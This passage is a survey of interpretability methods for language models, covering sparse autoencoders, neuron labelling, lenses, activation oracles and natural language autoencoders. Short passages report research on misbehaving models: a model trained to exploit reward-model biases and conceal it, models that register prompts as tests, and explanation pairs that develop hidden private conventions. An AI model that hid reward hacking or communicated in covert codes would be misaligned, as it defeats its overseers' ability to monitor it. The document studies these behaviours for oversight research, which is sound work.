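Each row of the table $W_{\text{enc}}$ gives the weights for reading one feature, and the constants in $b_{\text{enc}}$ set the thresholds. The decoder rebuilds the embedding from the feature values:

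$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}} f + b_{\text{pre}}$$

Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature, so $\hat{x}$ is a sum of directions, weighted by how strongly each feature is on. Training adjusts all the weights to minimise

$$|x - \hat{x}|^2 + \lambda \sum_k f_k$$

averaged over a large number of embeddings, with the columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ held at a fixed length. As in sparse coding, the first term penalises a poor copy and the second penalises switching features on. Without the second term, the network could make a perfect copy with a dictionary that means nothing.

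Suppose training has found the three directions in the "bug" example. For the bug in the soup, the encoder outputs 1, 0 and 0, and the decoder returns (1, 0), a perfect copy. For the moth in the computer, the encoder outputs 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and the decoder returns a vector in the right direction but half as long as the original.

The sparsity term also introduces errors. If $\lambda$ is 0.2 and "insects" has the value $f$, the loss for the bug in the soup is $(1 - f)^2 + 0.2f$. This is smallest when $f$ is 0.9, which makes the copy 10% too short.

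The same term can also favour the wrong dictionary. An exact copy of the vector for the moth in the computer needs a value of 1 on both "insects" and "software", which adds $2\lambda$ to the loss. A fourth dictionary entry for "insects in computers", pointing along that vector, would make the same copy and add only $\lambda$. If such sentences are common enough, training may add the combined entry even though the model represents the two properties separately. Researchers have since designed many variants of the sparse autoencoder, some of which limit the number of active features directly. All of them still select a dictionary for being compact and accurate, which does not guarantee that its entries are the model's own units of meaning.

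Dictionaries of learned features grew quickly between two Anthropic projects cited in *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026). In 2023, Bricken and colleagues broke a layer of 512 units into more than 4,000 features, and a later project extracted about 34 million from Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet.

These features don't come with names. To label one, a researcher runs the model on a large body of text, collects the passages where the feature has its highest values, and writes down what they have in common. When there are millions of features, a language model has to write the labels. Researchers can test a label by having another model use it to predict the feature's values on new text. *NeuronScope* (2026) uses this kind of feedback to revise its descriptions of single units, and gives a unit several descriptions if it responds to several things. In three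 open models, its descriptions matched the units' activity better than descriptions written in one pass.

### One direction, several clear meanings

Labelling features from the text that gives them the highest values can go badly wrong. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) showed this using the individual entries of BERT's vectors, before sparse autoencoders became popular.

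They ran the smaller BERT on 624,712 sentences from four collections: Quora questions, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and novels. For each sentence they took the last-layer vector of the marker that BERT puts at the start of a text, which is commonly used to represent the whole sentence. They then picked one entry of the vector and looked at the ten sentences with the highest values for it.

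The top sentences for entry 221 had a clear pattern within each collection, but the patterns were unrelated. On Quora, they included questions about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears, so a reader would have labelled the entry "meanings of songs". In the question-answering passages, they began with a date and described an event, such as an RAF pilot ramming a German bomber in 1940. In the novels, they described people taking out a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie.

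To find out how common this was, pairs of annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences. Each set contained sentences with the highest values on an entry, sentences with the highest values along a random direction, or random sentences. The annotators did not know whether a set was random.

| How the ten sentences were chosen | Both annotators saw a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
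|---|---|---|---|
| Highest on one entry (25 sets) | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| Highest along a random direction (33 sets) | 82% | 0% | 18% |
| At random (29 sets) | 14% | 48% | 38% |

Random directions looked as meaningful as BERT's own entries. Across the four collections, annotators found an average of 2.5 different patterns per entry.

The explanation is mostly geometric. BERT gives similar sentences similar vectors, so the vectors form clusters, and each collection of sentences occupies its own region. Suppose each vector has two numbers and we rank each collection's sentences by the first. On Quora, the highest-ranked cluster is questions about songs, at (5, 9). On Wikipedia, it is sentences with dates, at (5, −9). Both clusters top their lists with a value of 5, although their vectors have a cosine similarity of −0.53. The top ten sentences in each list resemble each other because they are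 neighbours, and would do so whatever the first number measured. From the top of a list, we can therefore see which cluster is at the edge of the collection, but not what changes as the value rises.

Unusual sentences added to the illusion. One Quora question about a line in a Dr. Dre song was in the top ten for 56 of the 768 entries, and the 1% of Quora sentences furthest from the others filled 48% of all top-ten places. The illusion persisted when Bolukbasi and colleagues left these sentences out, so outliers were not the main cause. Some of the patterns also depended on the annotator, as one reported 1.6 patterns per set and another 0.56.

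Bolukbasi and colleagues did find directions with a stable meaning by looking at the whole range of values. They sorted each collection's sentences into five groups, from the lowest values on an entry to the highest, and checked whether the frequency of a word rose or fell steadily from group to group. Within a single collection, 23 to 30% of the pairs of words and entries had a steady trend, compared with the 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.9% had one in all four collections, though chance would give practically none. The words with the most steady trends were mainly common ones like "can", "is" and "was", so the stable directions seem to have been less striking than the illusory ones.

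The experiment used whole-sentence vectors, and Bolukbasi and colleagues checked earlier layers only informally. But any label based on top examples can mislead in the same way, including the labels of a sparse autoencoder's features. Sparsity provides some protection. Every sentence has a value on every entry of BERT's vectors, so ten examples are a tiny part of what a label has to explain. A sparse feature is zero on most text, so its label has to explain only the text where the feature is active. The label may still miss the weaker values, and it needs testing on more than one kind of text.

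### Criticisms of sparse autoencoders

A dictionary never reproduces the embeddings perfectly, and the part it misses, called the error term, has no label. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) list error terms among the main drawbacks of learned features in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. An error term can affect the model's answer. In their experiments, which looked for the units responsible for a model's grammar, they followed the usual practice of counting the error term as one of those units if it had enough influence. An important part of such an explanation may therefore be whatever the dictionary missed.

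Dictionaries also have gaps that are harder to notice. A property may have no entry, or training may split it among several narrow ones. Researchers use the term absorption for cases where a general feature stays off because a more specific one already covers the input. For example, a feature for animals might respond to dogs and horses but not to snakes, because the dictionary has a separate entry for snakes that includes being an animal. Someone who relied on the "animals" feature would miss the snakes, even though its label fit all the top examples.

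Shi and colleagues report that, in 2026 work by Korznikov and colleagues, sparse autoencoders whose directions could barely move from their random starting positions scored nearly as well on several standard tests as fully trained ones. As with the random directions in BERT, a good score on those tests does not show that training has found the features the model uses.

The practical results were disappointing too. Arora and colleagues cite two 2025 studies, by Kantamneni and colleagues and by Wu and colleagues, as evidence that methods trained on labelled examples, such as simple linear probes, often do better than sparse autoencoders. To detect harmful requests, for example, one could train a probe on labelled requests or look for a dictionary feature that happens to match. Training can give the probe any direction, but the dictionary contains only directions learned for another purpose.

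However, the comparison concerns a task that doesn't require a dictionary. A probe requires someone to name a property and collect examples of it. A sparse autoencoder needs only unlabelled text, so it can reveal a property that nobody thought to look for, which a probe can then measure more accurately. The dictionary is therefore useful as a source of hypotheses, though this is less than its early supporters hoped for.

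Another reply is that if raising a feature's value changes the model's behaviour as the label predicts, the feature does something real, however imperfect the rest of the dictionary is. Shi and colleagues accept that learned features have proved useful for detecting and changing behaviour in particular settings. They also distinguish several strengths of evidence, from showing that a property can be read from a vector to predicting what the model will do in new cases. Most of the criticism applies to people who treat weak evidence as strong. The finding about random directions is an exception, because it means some popular tests provide almost no evidence about training.

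### The return to single neurons

Sparse autoencoders became popular because researchers believed that a model's own units were unreadable. In 2026 several groups challenged that belief.

The neurons here are units of the small network that processes each token after attention, not the entries of an embedding, although Bolukbasi and colleagues called those neurons. The network computes a long list of numbers from the token's vector, applies a nonlinear function to each number separately, and multiplies each result by its own fixed vector. It then adds these products to the embedding. Each number in the list is the activation of one neuron. Because the function treats each neuron separately, changing the axes here would change the calculation, and there is some pressure during training for features to line up with neurons.

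In January 2026, Arora and colleagues compared how many neurons and how many dictionary features it takes to account for a behaviour. They gave Llama-3.1-8B unfinished sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars", which should continue with "have" rather than "has". For each type of sentence, they ranked the neurons or features by their estimated influence on the choice of verb, kept the top ones, and set the rest to their average values. With a good set, the model still prefers the correct verb when everything outside the set is replaced by its average, but loses that preference when the set itself is replaced instead.

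About 200 neurons passed both tests almost perfectly, and sets of dictionary features were no smaller. Earlier work had reported much worse results for neurons. Arora and colleagues attribute most of the difference to earlier researchers measuring the network's output, where the neurons' contributions have already been summed into one vector. Sets chosen there had to be about a hundred times larger. A more accurate way of estimating influence closed the remaining gap. The study shows that describing this behaviour takes no more neurons than learned features. This does not make the neurons readable, though in a separate test on questions about state capitals, Arora and colleagues did find small groups of neurons with a recognisable function, such as getting from a city to its state.

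In October, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* counted positive and negative activations separately and estimated that about 90% of neurons in the open model Qwen3-32B had one main job. Another 7% or so had two related jobs, and 2 to 4% were not yet understood. Two results from 2023 were far worse. The median neuron in a small one-layer model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and a project Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable.

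Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, thinks that most apparent mixing comes from neurons that gain new triggers by association. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might call its triggers unrelated. The 90% figure is a preliminary estimate, and Cammarata warns that it depends on what counts as one job and how weak an activation one includes. One neuron, for instance, responds strongly to Trump and more weakly to MAGA hats and people around him.

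A companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many small networks. Setting the weakest 92.2% of those networks' activations to zero raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. AI agents then wrote descriptions of single neurons. Given a description, a second model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random ones with 95% accuracy. That test is fairly easy, because a rough label like "Colorado" is enough to reject most random passages. In a harder test, this second model predicted a neuron's strong activations token by token. Substituting these predictions for the real activations repaired 73% of the repairable damage from switching the neuron off.

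*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic, examines what neurons add to the embedding as well as what activates them. Shone and Dunlap read the added vectors with the J-lens, which finds the concepts in a model's vectors partway through its layers (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, *Circuits Updates*, 2026). One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the writer of the fourth Gospel. Both are called John, and the neuron raises the probability of "John". An automatic label based on the neuron's activations did not mention the name.

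Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron could still add one concept in one text and a different one in another, for example by switching from positive to negative. The result therefore helps someone explain a particular sentence, but it doesn't show that every neuron has a single meaning across texts.

The measurements cover four different things: how many units a behaviour needs, how many functions a neuron has, how well a description predicts the neuron's activity, and how many concepts the neuron adds at once. They all indicate that neurons are more usable than researchers thought in 2023, but none of them shows that superposition is absent from the embeddings.

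Not everyone accepts that each neuron has a single meaning. In August, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) at Anthropic still described neurons as polysemantic and treated dictionary learning as a remedy in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a reply to Goodfire, testingthewaters (2026) asks which texts the company used and wants tests on gibberish, malicious prompts and patterns that a model must learn from the prompt itself. This is a reasonable demand given what happened with BERT's entry 221.

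The number of neurons is another difficulty. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) counted how many neurons each of 23 open models must keep per token to limit the rise in its prediction error to 2.9%. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Even if every neuron had a perfect label, nobody could read 286,000 labels per token. Arora and colleagues showed that a narrow question, such as the choice between "have" and "has", needs far fewer neurons, so neurons are more useful for explaining one choice than for describing everything in an embedding.

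In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap report that labelled neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Sparse autoencoders have the same weakness, but neurons need no extra training.

The direct comparisons with human judges come from vision models, and they favour learned directions. Colin and colleagues (2026) found that people could interpret features from a learned dictionary more easily than neurons. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* similarly found that principal components, the perpendicular directions along which activations vary most, were easier to interpret than neurons in AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. Results on older image models may not carry over. Cammarata reports that almost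 no neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, another early image model, were easy to interpret, but that after improvements to the architecture, 99 to 100% were. A comparable test with human judges on a recent language model would help settle the dispute.

Clean neurons and superposed embeddings can exist in the same model. Linsefors (2026) expects this in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, partly because embeddings need compression much more than neurons do. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, has 14,336 neurons in each of its 32 layers, or 458,752 in all, and each adds its own fixed vector to embeddings with only 4,096 entries, so those vectors can't all be at right angles. Someone who can watch the model run can list the neurons that contributed to the embedding of "bug" and how much each one added, but someone who has only the finished embedding sees the total and needs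 a dictionary or some other method to take it apart.

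## Translating embeddings into sentences

A dictionary turns an embedding into a list of features, but someone still has to work out what each feature means. Other methods translate the vector directly into words. The simplest lists single tokens, and the most ambitious produces a few paragraphs of English.

### Lists of likely words

A language model scores each candidate for the next token by the dot product of the last layer's vector with that token's output vector. The logit lens applies the same step to a vector from a middle layer, as if the remaining layers did not exist. In the notation of Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*,

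$$\text{LL}_k(h) = \text{top}_k\,(W_U\, \text{norm}(h))$$

Here $W_U$ is the table of output vectors, "norm" is the rescaling that the model applies before its final step, and $k$ is the number of tokens to list, commonly 30.

The logit lens needs no training and works reasonably well in late layers, but earlier layers may arrange the same information differently. Suppose the output vectors are (1, 0) for "insect" and (0, 1) for "software", and the final embedding of "bug" in the soup sentence is (0.7, 0.3), so "insect" scores higher. If a middle layer stores the same information with the two entries swapped, as (0.3, 0.7), the logit lens wrongly ranks "software" first.

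The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, corrects for such differences. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, calculate how a small change to a vector at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ affects the last layer's vectors at that position and all later ones, $t'$. They average the result over positions and a thousand texts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \text{lens}(h) = \text{softmax}(W_U\, \text{norm}(J_\ell h))$$

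In the small example, $J_\ell$ would be the table that swaps the two entries, so "insect" would come first again. A vector's effect in any one text also depends on what the model is doing there, so the effect is averaged over many texts. The average shows which words the vector generally makes the model more likely to produce, now or later.

Gurnee and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about a painting. Halfway through the word "crookedly", the J-lens listed "arithmetic" in early layers, then "nine", then "seven". *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) gives an example from an open model, Qwen3.6-27B, which was describing a boot hitting "a sphere" without using the word "ball". In a middle layer, the J-lens gave the unnamed sport a probability of 0.54, while the logit lens listed fragments of punctuation at about 0.001.

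Each token has its own J-lens direction. Gurnee and colleagues use "J-space" to mean the set of vectors that can be built from a few of these directions, usually at most 25. The J-space accounts for no more than 10% of the variance in the model's vectors at any layer, but it has a large influence on what the model can report. When they asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport, "Soccer" was prominent in the J-lens. Swapping the amounts of the "Soccer" and "Rugby" directions made the model answer "Rugby".

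They then split the vectors for whole concepts into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. The inside part held a median of only 6 to 7% of the variance, but swapping it brought the new answer into the model's top five 59% of the time, compared with 5% for swapping the outside part at the same strength.

The model also uses information that the J-lens doesn't list. When the next word of a passage had to be an adjective, Sonnet 4.5 continued with "unacceptable", but the readout didn't include "adjective". That word appeared only when the task was to name the part of speech. A word's absence from the list is therefore weak evidence that the model isn't using the property it names. Both lenses also list separate tokens without connecting them, so a soup with a bug and a soup without one could look the same in the readout.

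### Asking questions about a vector

A full sentence can express that difference. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's vectors. Its prompt contains a placeholder token, and the program scales the vector and adds it to the placeholder's own vector after the second layer. According to Denamganaï, the training examples include questions about a hidden instruction and predicting the tokens before or after the vector's position. In Anthropic's *Activation Oracles*, an oracle recovers a secret word from the vectors of a model trained to play Taboo, in which the model gives hints for the word but never states it.

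The answers are hard to trust. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that released oracles often gave answers too vague to disprove, and invented details when pushed to be specific. Some apparent successes came from paraphrasing the text near the vector. An oracle is also a capable language model, so it can guess a likely answer from the question alone. Training an oracle, like training a probe, requires someone to know the right answers.

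### Natural Language Autoencoders

In May 2026, Anthropic published a method that requires neither a question nor a known answer. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two language models together. The verbaliser turns a vector $h$ into a short text $z$, which they call an explanation. The reconstructor, $R$, turns the text back into a vector without access to the original. Training aims to minimise the average squared error:

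$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,|h - R(z)|^2$$

If the text contained no information about the vector, the reconstructor could do no better than return the average vector every time. Chalnev (2026), in *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles*, independently had the same idea and found that the texts were often plausible but were mostly guesses about the surrounding context.

The verbaliser and the reconstructor both begin as copies of the model that produced the vector. The verbaliser gets a fixed prompt asking for a description, with the vector in place of one token's embedding. The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one the vector came from, usually about two thirds of the way through the model. It processes the description, then applies a learned linear map to its own last vector to reconstruct the original vector.

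The reconstructor is trained by ordinary regression, which adjusts its weights to bring $R(z)$ closer to $h$. The verbaliser needs reinforcement learning because its output is a choice of words, and the error can't be backpropagated through that choice. For the open models, the verbaliser writes several explanations of each vector, and training makes those with a smaller reconstruction error more probable.

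The usual score is the fraction of variance explained, which compares the error with that of always returning the average vector $\bar{h}$:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,|h - R(z)|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,|h - \bar{h}|^2}$$

Suppose there are only two vectors to describe, (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their average is (0.5, 0.5), at a squared distance of 0.5 from each. If the reconstructor returns (0.96, 0.28) and (0.28, 0.96), the squared error for each vector is 0.08, and the fraction of variance explained is 1 − 0.08/0.5 = 0.84.

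When the verbaliser and reconstructor started as plain copies of the model, the verbaliser wrote nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 summarise snippets of text by describing what a language model would be "thinking about" where each snippet ended. For a history of Korea that broke off at "Annals of the Jos", Claude wrote that the name of the Joseon dynasty needed completing. They then trained the verbaliser to produce these summaries from the vectors, and the reconstructor to produce the vectors from the summaries. The fraction of variance explained was about 0.3 to 0.4 after this first stage, and joint training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

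The verbaliser also learns to write readable English from the summaries, and a penalty during joint training discourages it from drifting from that style. In early experiments without the summaries, some runs produced garbled text even as the score rose. But Claude wrote the summaries from the text, without access to the vectors, so the verbaliser starts out imitating Claude's guesses about another model.

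Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the explanations became more informative during training by having a language model use them to answer questions with known answers. Scores rose for all three Claude models they tested, though sometimes only slightly. For Claude Opus 4.6, the score on a text classification test rose from 83% to 86%. A model given the original text would do well on all these tests, so researchers can use them to compare stages of training but not to show that the explanations contain information beyond what is in the text.

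### Changing a rhyme

A plan that the model hasn't yet written down is a better test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The explanation of the vector at the line break repeatedly mentioned "rabbit" as a likely ending, although the word had not yet appeared.

They then tested whether changing that part of the explanation would change the poem:

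1. In the explanation, replace "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese".
2. Run the reconstructor on both versions and subtract: $\Delta = R(z_{\text{edited}}) - R(z_{\text{original}})$.
3. Add this difference to the model's real vector at the line break, with $\alpha$ setting the strength:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,|h|\,\frac{\Delta}{|\Delta|}$$

4. Let the model write the second line.

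One result was "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". The change worked about half the time, with "mouse" and "house" about equally common. Other attempts produced broken lines, such as one about a mouse in the house of a cat. Replacing the whole vector with the edited reconstruction did not change the rhyme in Opus 4.6, but did in the older Claude Haiku 3.5, at a layer that earlier research had connected with planning rhymes.

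The experiment is good evidence that the vector at the line break affects the rhyme, and that "rabbit" in the explanation corresponds to something the model uses. It provides little evidence about the rest of the explanation, which included the heading "Foolish poetry!" and a line about a white jacket, neither of which was in the prompt.

Adding a direction for "mouse" might also make the model more likely to write "mouse" anywhere. A second experiment avoided this problem. The user asked for an odd number, but the instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even number. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in the explanation and added the resulting difference to the vector. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did with a random vector added, although the edit did not mention odd numbers as the answer.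 But the behaviour was fragile and did not seem to replicate through Anthropic's public service.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the explanation captured the model's belief about the reward. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) propose a weaker reading. The added vector may work like an extra instruction that even numbers are penalised. The experiment would then show that the state influences the answer, but not whether the state is a belief, a representation of the instructions or a disposition to give a certain answer.

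### Tracing a fault to its cause

The method has helped to find a real fault in early versions of Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one such conversation, the explanations mentioned Russian before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne".

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined five conversations, each with a switch to a different language. In all five, references to the eventual language appeared in the explanations well before the model used it, while references to other foreign languages stayed near zero. This suggested that the model had learned to guess a user's native language from slight cues. They suspected the cause was training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language.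 A search of the training data found such examples, which confirmed the hypothesis without relying on the explanations.

The researchers checked another case with a different method. A user asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a tool that they had rigged to return 492. The model reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the discrepancy. The explanations suggested that it had worked out 491 beforehand and used that answer. An attribution graph, which estimates how much each learned feature contributes to an output, supported this account by showing that features for numbers ending in 91 were already active while the model was processing the problem.

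A harder test used a version of Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit supposed biases in the system that scores its answers, and to hide this. For instance, it put chocolate in recipes. An AI agent had to find the common cause of these habits without access to the training data. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic's announcement, reports that agents with the explanations succeeded only 12 to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for agents with other tools.

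Anthropic also uses the explanations to estimate how often a model represents a situation as a test without mentioning it. The explanations indicated this for 26% of problems in a popular coding benchmark and for less than 1% of real conversations on the company's website. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the measure fell or stayed the same when they made test prompts more realistic, and changed as expected when they added or subtracted a vector associated with being tested. Šekrst and Geld object that a state representing artificial prompts or benchmark formatting would respond in the same way, so these checks can't establish that the model believes it is being tested.

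### Invented details

Explanations often contain details that are not in the text, an error researchers call confabulation. Lin and Chanin (2026) call it a significant shortcoming in *Natural Language Autoencoders*, their introduction to a public demonstration of the method on two open models. In one of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' examples, the explanation for a text about Korean historical records included the name of a source that the text did not mention.

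Claims about general themes are more reliable than claims about specifics. In Anthropic's figures for Opus 4.6, cited by Zhang and Turner (2026) in *How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders*, 64% of claims about the theme were plausible, compared with 28% about a named person or thing and 24% about a detail. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend reading the explanations for themes.

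They also checked whether claims recur, by producing explanations for the last ten tokens of each text and counting how many of the earlier nine explanations repeated each claim made at the last token. True claims recurred more often than false ones. Repetition is useful but not independent confirmation, because neighbouring tokens share most of their context and the same verbaliser describes them all, so it could repeat the same mistake.

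Another check is to delete a claim from the explanation and measure how much the error in rebuilding the embedding rises. On average, deleting true claims raised the error more than deleting false ones, but the results varied too much to verify single claims. The strongest checks don't rely on the explanation, and include inspecting the training data, changing the prompt and intervening on the model.

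Even a perfectly accurate explanation would leave much out. When the fraction of variance explained is between 0.6 and 0.8, the reconstruction misses 20 to 40% of the variance, and no text describes the missing part. It may include distinctions for which people have no adequate concept, which *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) argues is possible. An autoencoder also covers only one layer. In the test with the chocolate recipes, the explanations from an autoencoder for a later layer included particular biases but never the general idea that connected them.

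Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the verbaliser writes about 500 tokens for each vector, which makes it impractical to explain every token in a text longer than about ten thousand tokens.

### What a good reconstruction proves

The training objective does not require an explanation to be true. Šekrst and Geld distinguish identifying a vector from explaining what it does. They imagine an explanation that associates a vector with words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and adds that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The words alone may be enough to rebuild the vector. If so, the reconstructor does not need the claim about what the model is deciding, and replacing that claim with a false account of the model's purpose might hardly change the score.

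Denamganaï proves a more general version of this point. Suppose the verbaliser always wrote "soup" for code and "code" for soup, and the reconstructor swapped them back. The rebuilt vectors would be the same, but a person would misunderstand every explanation containing either word. Even a perfect reconstruction score therefore cannot rule out such a convention.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. The score fell only slightly, so any such code did not depend on exact wording or order. But if the explanations used "soup" to mean "code" and "code" to mean "soup", the swap would probably survive translation into French. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, used small artificial tasks in which the true content of every vector was known. In all five standard training runs,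 the reconstructor came to rely on false wording. A separately trained reconstructor relied much less on that wording, which indicates that the first pair had developed a private convention.

Zhang and Turner showed that, in a larger model, the score depends little on whether the summaries are true. They trained autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B after changing the starting summaries. When every summary ended with a demand for the destruction of Carthage, joint training removed the sentence within 100 steps, presumably because a constant sentence took up space without helping reconstruction. They then told Claude to make the summaries false.

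| Starting summaries | Variance explained at the end | Plausible claims at the start | Plausible claims at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| False | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The two versions rebuilt the vectors almost equally well, although more than 99% of the second one's claims were implausible. This is perhaps partly because even the false summaries usually quoted the last word of the text correctly. An autoencoder that started from only the paragraph about the last token scored 0.67, so a few correct words may be enough for most of the score.

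Dingeto's test of a released autoencoder for the same model supports the same conclusion. Replacing a specific claim with a false alternative noticeably worsened the reconstruction for only about 2% of 1,517 claims. The true share is probably higher, because the test also missed most cases of a topic known to be in the vector. But paraphrasing the explanations did little harm to the reconstruction, while masking their content words ruined it, so the score seems to depend mostly on the gist.

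Training may even make the details less accurate. Anthropic found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat, but Lek, Xia and colleagues retrained the method on three open models and found that the rate rose as reconstruction improved (*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, 2026). The explanations became more useful at the same time. Given only an explanation from one of Anthropic's four released autoencoders, a language model could pick the true continuation of a text from ten candidates at least 96% of the time.

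Lek and colleagues suggest that part of the problem is requiring the reconstructor to make a single best guess. Suppose a vector could point north, south, east or west, and an explanation rules out east and west. The average of north and south is zero, as is the average of all four directions, so the explanation doesn't improve the reconstructor's best guess and earns no reward. Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor the explanation and a noisy copy of the vector, from which it must remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies between north and east, an explanation that rules out east improves the reconstruction.

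This table gives the percentage of claims that the source text contradicts or does not support:

| Model | Anthropic's released version | Standard method, retrained | Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6 | 83.7 | 71.9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1 | 77.8 | 60.8 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | – | 81.3 | 72.8 |

Flow-NLA reduces the problem, but most claims remain unsupported. The measure is somewhat too strict, because it compares claims with the text rather than with the vector. A correct claim about a planned word, such as "rabbit" at the line break, could count as unsupported.

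Denamganaï tested more directly whether the explanations help someone tell truth from falsehood. For each of about 95 real conversations, a language model wrote a true account and several fluent alternatives with one or two false claims. Another language model then ranked the accounts using an explanation. Scores ran from 0% for unrelated evidence to 100% for a perfect ranking. The ranking model scored 12% with the explanations for Qwen2.5-7B and about 25% with those for Gemma-3-12B, compared with 92 to 100% when it was given the conversation itself. It scored 19% with an activation oracle's answers and at most 7% with the logit lens. The explanations were much better for finding which conversation a vector came from.

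In that test, anyone could have found the answer by reading the conversation. The explanations would be more valuable if they revealed facts that the text doesn't settle, so Denamganaï also tested whether they revealed that a hint in the prompt had caused the model's answer to a multiple-choice question. Running the model again without the hint showed whether the hint had caused the answer. A linear probe could detect the hint's influence in the vectors of both models, but the explanations never mentioned the hint. These models have only 7 and 12 billion parameters, and Anthropic's explanations for Opus 4.6 contain far more plausible claims, so the method may do better on larger models.

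## Whether users and a model can share the meaning of a word

The methods described so far all produce words: a probe outputs "insect", a scale gives "animate", and a verbaliser produces several paragraphs. Users take these words in their ordinary sense, which assumes that something in the model has the same meaning as a word in their own language. Whether that assumption holds depends on what someone has to grasp to understand a representation's content, or what it is about. Philosophers and linguists disagree on this, and even on whether the user needs to look at the vector.

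### Links to the world

In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) imagine that a bank rejects Lucie's mortgage application because a program called SmartCredit rates her a high risk. SmartCredit is a neural network that turns some numbers into another number. Cappelen and Dever ask what makes its output mean that Lucie is a high risk.

Externalists don't expect to learn whether users and a model share the meaning of a word from the network's calculations alone, because they hold that what a symbol is about depends partly on things outside the mind or machine that uses it. The view goes back to work by Saul Kripke, Hilary Putnam and Tyler Burge in the 1970s. In Putnam's example, a distant planet has a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition. People there could be just like us on the inside, but their word "water" would refer to the other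 liquid, because that is the one they have dealt with. Similarly, whether a banknote is money depends on who issued it and what people accept, not on its paper and ink.

The same reasoning applies to networks. Suppose a lender trains a network on customer records, where the final column marks missed mortgage payments. A phone company trains a network of the same design on its own records, where the final column marks unpaid phone bills. By coincidence the two tables contain the same numbers, and the networks start from the same weights, so training makes them identical. A warning is about mortgages if it comes from the lender's network and about phone bills if it comes from the phone company's. Nobody could discover this difference by inspecting the vectors, because they are the same in both networks.

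Kripke's theory of names explains how such links could work. Someone names a person or a city, and the name passes from speaker to speaker. A later speaker can use the name "Napoleon" to refer to Napoleon while being badly wrong about who he was. Cappelen and Dever find a counterpart in SmartCredit's training. People labelled past customers as high or low risk, and the system's outputs inherit the meaning those labels already had.

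Experts can also settle what a word covers. In one of Burge's examples, a patient believes that arthritis has spread to his thigh. His belief is false, because arthritis affects only joints, but it is still about arthritis, since he uses the word as doctors do.

Cappelen and Dever reject the "alien contents" that someone who looked only at the calculations might assign to SmartCredit's outputs, such as taking "high risk" to mean whatever odd combination of inputs triggers it. There is a good reason to agree with them, because an output that meant whatever triggered it could never be wrong, and Lucie may well want to complain that "high risk" is wrong about her.

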